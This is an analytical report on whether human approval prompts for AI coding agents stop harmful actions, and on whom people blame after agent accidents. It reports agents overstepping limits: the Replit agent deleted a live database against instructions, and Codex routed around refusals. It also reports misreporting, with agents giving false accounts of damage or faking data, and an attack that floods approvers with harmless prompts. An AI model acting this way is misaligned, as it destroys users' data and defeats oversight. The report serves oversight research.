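These figures are self-reported by volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. If everyone who claims to read requests carefully would refuse a clearly dangerous command, the catch rate should be at least 48%, but the testers caught only 13.6%. The two groups did different work in different settings, so the gap doesn't prove that survey respondents overestimate how careful they are, though a third of them said they had become less careful over time.

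### Why dangerous commands get through

People respond less and less to something that keeps repeating, a process called habituation. This can happen without their being tired or deciding to ignore it. One of Salerno's interviewees worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones.

Researchers described this long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recounts work from around 2010 which found that few phone users read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. The same work found that people accepted consent boxes out of habit when the boxes resembled familiar ones, and that how well a security warning works depends heavily on its design.

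An agent's good record can also contribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Habituation takes repetition, but people can have this bias from the first prompt, which may help explain why testers caught so little even early in a session. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Those who noticed something wrong had trusted AI less at the outset, at 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96 for the rest. The difference is small and doesn't show that trust caused the misses.

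Expertise did not help in that study. People with advanced technical experience noticed 6.8% of the attacks in the basic version, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues think experts judged the quality of the agent's output and took its process for granted.

Approvers can also miss a harmful action because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when the screen also described the consequences. Unclear prompts probably explain less of Anthropic's result because its commands were clearly dangerous, though the danger may have been less obvious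 to testers busy with something else than to the study's designers.

Approvers can stop fewer harmful actions when an agent asks about more of its actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the approver's attention as a limited resource that every prompt uses up. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent asks about 200 actions in one session, 5 of them harmful and spread evenly, and the approver catches 17% of the harmful ones during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. She catches 8% overall, or 0.4 harmful actions on average. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 50 actions that look riskiest, and these include four of the five harmful ones. She catches 17% of the four, or about 0.7 on average. She therefore stops more harmful actions with fewer prompts, provided that the agent is good at choosing what to ask about.

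An attacker could exploit the same weakness by having the agent send a flood of harmless requests before the harmful one. Turan's results come from a model of a person who gets tired, and Turan presents them as a reason to run a study with real people.

### What gets through in 1,000 prompts

Suppose an approver answers 1,000 prompts and 5 of the actions are harmful. That rate is a guess, but one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use makes it plausible. Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions would have prompted a user for approval, and that the automated reviewer denied 7 of those 720, or about 1%. Some of the seven may have been harmless, and the reviewer may have missed other actions that were harmful.

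| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.25 | 4.75 | Over 99.9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.68 | 4.32 | Over 99.9% |
| 89% (automated reviewer) | 4.45 | 0.55 | 44% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent. Even with an 89% catch rate, a user should expect some harmful actions to get through over thousands of actions. If the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's staff applies, the automated reviewer would also block about four of the 995 harmless actions, so roughly half of its blocks would be mistakes.

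The example also shows why approvers rarely learn that they are missing harmful actions. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts, as Claude Code users do, refuses 30 in 1,000. At a catch rate of 13.6%, fewer than one of those would be harmful, and the rest would be false alarms or actions she didn't want for other reasons. About 966 of the 970 she approves do no harm, so she learns from experience, correctly, that approving is almost always fine.

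### Why some experiments find higher catch rates

Other researchers have found that people stop harmful actions far more often than Anthropic found. In Hossain's study, people with a conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful requests. In Yan's study, people who had to approve or block each action of a simulated assistant blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, though some of those actions were as mild as buying travel insurance for $12.

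Harmful requests made up 6 of the 12 requests in Hossain's experiment and 7 of the 18 in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when one image in ten showed one, and a smaller share when half did. All the images came from the same set, so the cancerous cells were no harder to recognise when they were rare.

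When cancerous cells were rarest, a majority vote among seven students gave worse results, because most students misjudged the cancerous cells on their own. Companies that want several people to approve an action would do better to let any one of them refuse it.

The prevalence effect partly reflects sound reasoning. Suppose a feature, such as a long command with an unfamiliar address, is ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, as in Hossain's study, a request with that feature is harmful 91% of the time. If only 5 in 1,000 are harmful, a request with that feature is harmful about 5% of the time. Refusing is the obvious choice in the first case but usually unnecessary in the second. Stopping to check may still be right when a whole database could be lost, but an approver who has had twenty false alarms in a row may not think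 so.

Participants in Hossain's study also refused 8.3% of harmless requests. If they behaved the same way in the example, they would refuse about 85 of the 1,000 prompts, nearly three times as many as Claude Code users refuse. Their catch rate therefore depended partly on how readily they refused, and few people would keep refusing that readily at work.

Rarity alone can't account for the differences. Every task in Li's study contained an attack, yet in the basic version people noticed something wrong only 8.6% of the time. Nobody had told them to look for attacks, and their job was to pick a candidate or answer some emails. Hossain's participants only had to approve or deny actions, and they made just 12 decisions after two for practice. An engineer at work is more like Li's participants. When Li and colleagues interrupted people with an alert about a suspicious output, they noticed a problem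 25% of the time, so an interruption can help if it appears at the right moment and gives a reason for concern.

### What a prompt can do without a refusal

Catch rates measure only refusals, but a prompt could also prevent harm in other ways, most simply by delaying the agent. While the agent waits, the approver might remember something, or a colleague might ask what she is doing. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Yan treated this time as a drawback, and none of these studies counted harms that a delay averted.

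An approver who has glanced at a command may also be quicker to see what went wrong and stop the agent before it does more. But people can interrupt an agent without an approval prompt. In Anthropic's usage data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, even though experienced users approved fewer actions individually. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. An interruption would come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in seconds.

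Agents might also propose fewer harmful actions when they know a person has to approve them, but nobody seems to have tested this. Trębacz and colleagues worry that an agent under pressure to finish a task will instead treat approval as one more obstacle. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. But at OpenAI, agents take a safer path in more than half of cases after an automated reviewer blocks them and explains why.

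Of these measurements, only Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions could have detected harm that prompts prevented without a refusal, because it counted the harm done, however it came about. If prompts prevented much harm this way, sessions with manual approval should have had less harm than we would expect from the testers' 13.6%. They contained serious unrequested harm more than twice as often as automated sessions, though that may be because people chose manual approval for their riskiest work.

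## What do reports of agent accidents show about approval?

Anthropic's testers faced planted commands that could do no damage. Evidence about real damage comes mostly from what users and companies choose to report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers found that the model's mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, weaknesses in the program around the model in 218, and user review in 105. These counts overlap because an incident could have several causes.

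The study counts those 105 reports under user review, but in 80 of them the action was approved automatically and nobody reviewed it. Typically, the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 reports, the prompts gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems.

### What the 290 reports can't show

Of the 290 reports, 205 are issues that users filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

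Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers looked for causes in all 290, so the figure of 105 is not a count of accidents. Some reports only complain about too many prompts, including one in which users of OpenAI's Codex describe 20 to 30 per task.

The reports also can't show how often approval works, because when someone refuses a bad command, nothing breaks and there is usually nothing to report. Even if prompts stopped nine out of ten harmful actions, nearly all the reports would be about the ones that got through. The collection contains at least one exception, in which a user asked GitHub's Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the permission prompt prevented it.

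The reports also don't establish that turning prompts off is dangerous. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of them, close to the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that begin with permission checks off. This similarity is weak evidence that skipping prompts makes little difference, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and many of the reports involve no accident.

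Users may also be more willing to report some failures than others. A GitHub issue is usually a complaint to the software's developers, so someone whose agent ignored a setting has a good reason to file one. Someone who clicked "allow" without reading may prefer not to report the mistake.

Approvals were much more prominent in Yan's experiment, which recorded every decision, than in public reports. Among participants who had set standing rules, 148 actions outside the assigned task went ahead. People approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran under rules that allowed them. Most of these participants' rules required a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how common such approvals are at work, but it gives some reason to think that public reports undercount them.

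### Five accidents compared

A few accidents attracted enough attention that the people involved explained what happened.

| Accident | Was there a prompt, and what did it say? | Could the person have understood and stopped the action? | Whom did those involved hold responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: Replit's agent deletes a customer's live database | No known prompt. The customer had told the agent to show him changes first. | He says it gave no warning. | The customer blamed the product, and Replit's chief executive accepted this. |
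| December 2025: Kiro, a coding agent, takes down an AWS service | Neither side describes one. | Probably, if someone had seen the plan to delete the system | Amazon blamed "user error". Some employees blamed the decision to let the agent work alone. |
| February 2026: OpenClaw deletes a researcher's email | No. She had told the agent to wait for her word. | She understood, but couldn't stop it from her phone. | The researcher blamed herself. |
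| February 2026: Claude Code deletes Alexey Grigorev's course database | No formal prompt. The agent said in the chat that it would run `terraform destroy`. | He could have stopped it, but didn't know what the command would now delete. | Grigorev blamed himself. |
| March 2026: an engineer at Amazon's online shop follows an AI tool's wrong advice | No known prompt. The engineer acted on the advice. | Probably, by checking the advice | Amazon blamed "user error" by an engineering team. |

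None of these accounts describes a person clicking "allow" on a formal approval prompt for the harmful action. The accidents are still informative about approval because each involved some other way of keeping a person in control.

### Agents that were supposed to ask

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tested OpenClaw successfully on a small inbox for weeks before she connected it to her main one. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. Her messages didn't stop it, and she had to run to the computer the agent was using.

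The size of the inbox seems to have been the cause. When a conversation gets too long for a model to process, the surrounding program may replace the older parts with a summary (compaction). According to Dataconomy, the large inbox triggered a process that removed her safety instruction. That instruction was just a sentence in the agent's conversation, and nothing else made the agent wait for approval.

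Yan takes the case as evidence that a limit stated in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. In 56 of the 290 reports, an agent didn't follow its instructions. In 28 of those, compaction had removed the instruction, and the researchers point out that a better model alone can't solve this problem.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake". Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said that if someone in Yue's position has this problem, everyone should be asking whether these systems have been rigorously tested. She also criticised "accountability laundering", in which a company excuses itself by blaming the algorithm. A company could also excuse itself by saying that the user approved the action, but Yue hadn't approved anything.

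Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, had also given his agent an instruction rather than an enforced limit. He was trying out Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reported that the agent disregarded his directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" and deleted his live database. The agent then told him that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

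Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, according to NDTV. In the larger collection, where the researchers could tell how an agent responded to the harm it had done, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. An approver who relies on the agent's description of a command may therefore also have to rely on its description of the damage.

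Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation protects customers' live data even if the agent doesn't follow their instructions.

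### Amazon's two cases of "user error"

Kiro is an AI coding tool that Amazon sells to AWS customers and also uses itself. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times in February, describes the December outage. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

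The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the newspaper also found AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

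Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the disruption affected one service in one region and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. Amazon calls the report of a second outage at AWS false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event in question took place elsewhere in the company.

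According to both accounts, Kiro could delete a live system because it, or the engineer it was working for, had too much access. Neither account mentions a careless approval. A prompt with the words "delete and recreate the environment" would have given anyone who saw it a much clearer warning than "Remove duplicate resources".

The term "user error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The engineer might have chosen the permissions or used a role that somebody else had configured. AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as one person's mistake. The Decoder similarly argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with a simple story of user error.

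Amazon's defence of Kiro relied partly on an approval prompt that the engineer may never have seen. If a tool asks for approval by default, whatever it does after someone changes the settings can look like the user's doing. Holding the user responsible is fair if the engineer knowingly turned the prompts off, but less fair if an employer set up the tool that way or encouraged staff to let it work unsupervised.

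In the second case, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week at Amazon's online shop, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team, and its own systems for letting the error affect more than it should have.

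This engineer did more than an approver does, because the tool only gave advice and the engineer acted on it. That makes it easier to attribute the mistake to the engineer. But by Amazon's own account, the tool drew a wrong conclusion from a page the company had left out of date. How much to expect of the engineer depends partly on whether the tool showed its source, which Amazon doesn't say in its statement.

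Internal documents gave AI a larger role. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to such changes before the meeting. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

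If the report about sign-offs is right, Amazon responded to one person trusting bad advice by having a second person approve changes. A senior engineer might recognise a bad change from experience, but could easily miss the mistake if they see only the finished change and not the outdated page that led to it.

### A deletion the user agreed to

Grigorev is the only person in these five cases known to have gone along with the destructive step itself. His two accounts differ slightly. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he writes that the agent announced it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources separately. That "looked logical", so he didn't stop it. In his interview with Rootly, he says the agent suggested the step and he agreed.

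Either way, this happened in an ordinary chat. He had permission prompts switched off, so the command could run without his answer. But he had a chance to object, which makes his position close to an approver's.

He teaches Terraform, so he was also well qualified to judge the command. But he hadn't noticed the agent unpacking his old state file into the working folder. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the file in that folder and then run the command by hand, because he knows exactly what the command does.

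Earlier that evening, he had caught a different mistake when the agent began creating a long list of resources. The site already existed, so this made no sense to him, and he stopped the agent partway through. He could see that list, but he had not noticed the change of state file. A prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would have given him no new information, but a list of what the command was about to delete might well have saved the database.

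The agent had earlier warned him against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as the old one, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If he had listened, the command probably couldn't have reached the course database.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and Tom's Hardware likewise attributes it to "improper supervision". Grigorev lists other faults besides agreeing to the command, including backups he hadn't fully tested and a database that was too easy to delete. He told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach the live system at all. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself.

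### Four ways approval fails

The accidents and the larger collection of reports fit four patterns, though some cases belong to more than one.

| Pattern | An example from the 290 reports | Among the five accidents |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | A user clicked "allow always" while installing software, and Google's Gemini CLI deleted the contents of the home directory. | Kiro, as far as the accounts reveal |
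| A prompt bypassed | A Claude Code extension ran every shell command without asking, although its settings required approval. | Yue and Lemkin, whose agents ignored or lost an instruction to ask |
| A prompt not understood | Codex showed only the first of several commands joined together. | Grigorev, who knew the command but not what it would delete |
| A prompt approved | A user kept approving the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts. | Grigorev, who agreed in the chat |

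The engineer at Amazon's shop fits none of the four patterns, having acted on the advice without an agent carrying anything out.

When there is no approval prompt, the human decision comes earlier, when someone grants access or turns the prompts off. Watching the agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions because it can act faster than a person can intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or more than 460 a second.

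When an agent bypasses an approval prompt, the user has usually asked to approve its actions but had no chance to. Most of the responsibility then seems to belong to whoever built the check, though a user who relies only on an instruction to the agent may share it. Masad responded to Lemkin as one would hope in such a case.

Misunderstood prompts are harder to judge because a prompt can be accurate and still mislead. Walker, a developer, discusses `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, a command that deleted someone's home directory. The first three names are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. Walker thought the first half looked fine. An approver who missed the end would have had the full command on the screen, unlike someone using the version of Codex that hid the later commands.

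If approval relocates blame, people hold the approver responsible for harm they would otherwise have blamed on the agent, its maker or an employer. Accidents in which a person approved the agent's prompt are the ones that could support this claim, especially when the approver had no real chance of understanding the action. The approver would then become a moral crumple zone.

Grigorev's case only weakly supports the claim. He lacked a crucial fact but could have checked it, and he blamed himself without any company pointing to his approval. Yue also blamed herself, though she hadn't approved anything, and Amazon blamed a user without mentioning an approval. Users can evidently be blamed, by themselves or by others, whether or not they approved the action.

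Replit and Amazon may have assigned blame differently for reasons that had little to do with approval. Replit accepted the blame when its customer had asked to be consulted, while Amazon blamed the user of a tool that asks for approval by default. But Replit was also answering a customer who had complained in public, and Amazon was talking about its own staff. Separating the effect of approval from these circumstances would take experiments that vary only whether somebody approved the action.

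People don't always blame themselves for actions they approved. One user approved a series of deletions without reading the prompts, then described this on Reddit in a post whose title was about AI repeatedly deleting important files.

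## Whom do onlookers blame when an approved action causes harm?

No published experiment appears to compare how people judge the same accident caused by an AI agent when a human had approved the action and when no one had. In the closest experiments, participants judge drivers, doctors and bank staff who shared a task with a machine, and some of these studies vary whether the person could have stepped in. They help test an idea that the researcher Madeleine Elish drew from real accidents.

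### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if she had little control, while the system keeps its good reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A valve then opened to release pressure but failed to close, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup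 pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organisation but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage concentrated on them and largely passed over the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with the faulty pipe for weeks. Similarly, the engineer in the database example did damage because her screen misled her.

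If Elish is right, onlookers will tend to blame a machine and its maker less when a person is beside the machine, even if that person can do very little, and to blame the person for more than she controlled. It would count against the idea if they barely blamed someone who lacked the time or information to act, or if they blamed the company just as much whether or not a person was there.

Elish doesn't expect onlookers to blame the human operator after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to "Computer Mistake". She points out that the technician couldn't have known, that the machine had plainly malfunctioned, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it.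 Her explanations are sensible, but she gives them after the fact, and because she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, they can't show how often operators are blamed.

She also discusses Tesla's 2015 proposal that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved by clicking the turn signal, which is very close to an approval prompt. That year Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said of the company's steering software that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

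### Drivers who share control with a car

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be human or machine. In the cases closest to a careless approval, the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

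In the first study, with 786 people, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine when the two shared a car. Much of the gap came from leniency towards the machine. A machine that drove into the pedestrian scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when it was a human, although the machine had done the same thing in both cases. Part of that drop may be fair, because the machine made both mistakes in the all-machine car, but Elish's idea also predicts the drop.

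In the best sample, 2,000 people representative of the US population read realistic news articles about a crash in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. They blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine. An earlier group of 375 read similar articles and blamed the human nearly 11 points more, so the smaller gap probably reflects who took part. The 2,000 people judged only cars with shared control, so whether a human backup lowers the machine's blame has not been tested in that sample.

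An approver who lets a harmful command through resembles the human backup, and these results suggest that onlookers will blame her at least as much as the agent. However, the stories made it clear that the backup should have swerved. In other versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian. In those versions, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the one who hadn't, and which of them was human made almost no difference. So onlookers may put most of the blame on the agent if they think the approver made a reasonable decision based on a misleading prompt.

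### An option that nobody used

The human backups in Awad's study could have saved the pedestrian. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) examines people who could have taken control but didn't. In its main experiment, as described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, while the rest read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen to let it drive.

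In experiments by Arnestad and colleagues, people held the owner of a self-driving car more responsible for harm it caused if the car had a manual mode. They also thought the owner deserved more criticism and punishment. The results were the same for a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and a stock-picking program. According to the researchers, this happens even when the person lacks the time or ability to take over.

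In these stories the car was a safer driver than a human, so the owner's choice of the automatic mode was sensible, and carelessness was not a reason to blame the owner more. In a further experiment with 454 Americans, people saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident when the car had a manual mode, and found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it. They did so even when they knew the AI was less likely to make a mistake than a human.

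This is the best experimental support for the moral crumple zone, because the person gets extra blame for control that is mostly nominal. But the company can still keep most of the blame. People considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, and the hospital more liable than the surgeon, though less so when there was a manual mode.

A "refuse" button is an option of this kind, and its presence could make an approver look more responsible even if the prompt gave her no reason to use it. The owner is even more like someone who has switched off approval prompts, since both could have kept control and chose not to. After the Kiro outage, Amazon pointed out that the tool asks for authorisation by default, which gave the public the same reason to blame the user.

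### Jurors and the radiologist

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing something on a scan, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one of the two cases. Within each case, the radiologist's mistake stayed the same and only the information about AI changed.

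| What the jurors read about AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An approver usually agrees with the agent, like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. The AI's matching mistake seems to have protected that radiologist only slightly, unless the jurors knew how often the AI was wrong. An engineer who approved a harmful command might therefore avoid more blame by showing how often the agent's descriptions are misleading than by saying that the agent had described the command as safe.

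The harshest judgement fell on the radiologist who overruled a correct warning. An approver who clicks "allow" after an automated reviewer has flagged a command would be in the same position. Jurors would see only the one correct warning, though the approver might have seen twenty false alarms that week. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and says that knowing its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

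The participants judged only the radiologist, not the company that sold the AI, so the experiment can't show whether blame shifted from one to the other.

In a follow-up, mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 of them judged a radiologist who had called a scan normal although the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 75% found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. A log showing that an approver had opened a preview of the command might similarly protect her, even if she had overlooked the problem. This protection is less clear when no system has raised an alarm, as is usual with approval prompts. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody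 knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

People sometimes blame the AI system itself, but a court can't make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how people reassign the AI's share of the fault when they have to give it to someone else. In their experiment, published in November, 199 Americans acted as jurors, and each judged two of four cases. The cases involved a kidnapping that scammers faked with AI, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

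The jurors first learned what counts as fault in a negligence case. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one of them. Jurors did so more often in the leaked manuscript and data loss cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm. How human-like they considered the AI systems they use themselves made little or no difference.

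Three jurors happened to start with the same split of blame for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then differed in what they did with the AI's 15%.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | What the juror did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | Gave the AI's whole share to the company |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Increased everyone's share in proportion |
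| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Moved blame to the victim and user, and took some off the company |

Whether juror P099 shifted blame onto the victim and the user depends on how the juror should have assigned it. One view is that the company should answer fully for the AI, as an employer answers for an employee. On that view, P099 shifted eight points of blame from the company to the victim and the user. By the same measure, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI (73%).

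The other view is that removing the AI should leave the ratios between the remaining three shares unchanged. Those shares originally add up to 85%, so each should be divided by 0.85, which gives almost exactly P099's second answer. By this measure, only jurors like P033 moved blame, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. This excludes two answers that had assigned all the blame to the AI, which left no ratios to preserve. Both percentages count answers rather than jurors and ignore very small changes.

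The range is wide because the two figures measure different things, so a larger sample would not narrow it. The 27% is better evidence that some people lean against victims and users, since simple rescaling can't explain it. The 73% matters more to someone who thinks companies should be responsible for whatever their AI does. One juror who took that view wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

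Jurors blamed victims nearly as often as users. By the stricter measure, they blamed only the user in 13 answers, only the victim in 10, and both in 3. This fits the moral crumple zone only loosely, because the victim usually wasn't operating anything. The researchers had written the victims as somewhat careless. In the data loss case, for instance, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test removing a human from the list, so jurors might redistribute a missing person's share of the blame in the same way.

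None of the four accidents involved an approval prompt, and in the data loss case the AI deleted the files without asking anyone. The study shows whom people may blame once they have ruled out blaming the AI, but not whether they blame a user more for clicking "allow".

### Blaming the company instead

In some experiments, people blame the AI more than the human involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes a case in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI decided by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had instead told the AI to hack the accounts, a different group rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

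An approver falls between these two users. She didn't think of the harmful step, but she agreed to it before it happened. Onlookers may treat her much like the user who asked for the hacking if the approval prompt made the step clear, or more like the user who asked for money if it read only "transfer funds".

A later version added the company that had developed the AI and had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the problem. Participants judged the company to be about as much a cause of the harm as the AI, whose ratings hardly changed. They gave the user who had only asked for money lower ratings than the earlier group had, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised the ratings. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two groups were separate and recruited at different times.

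The company's failure may not be the whole reason. In another version, which had no company, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame when the request was innocent still fell from about 50 to 28. People may blame a user less when there are more parties to blame.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite pattern when nobody knew who had made the mistake. Participants read about a two-person bank team that had mishandled loan applications. In the two studies with outside observers, each with about 600 people, observers held a human employee 9 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. People who imagined being the employee also took 7 to 10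 points more responsibility. Participants seem to have reasoned that an AI has little freedom to act on its own, so the human must have been in charge. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

That differs from Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, in which people felt about equally responsible whether they shared a decision with a computer or a person. Their participants made real choices and knew exactly what the computer could do, whereas participants in Nyilasy's study had to guess who had caused the mistake.

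### What decides between the person and the company

Studies disagree partly because researchers chose different comparisons. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found that people blamed a machine driver more than a human driver for the same mistake when each was driving alone. Awad and Levine found that people blamed the human more when a human and a machine shared a car. Both findings can be true if people hold a machine to a high standard when it drives alone and a lower one when a human is supposed to be watching.

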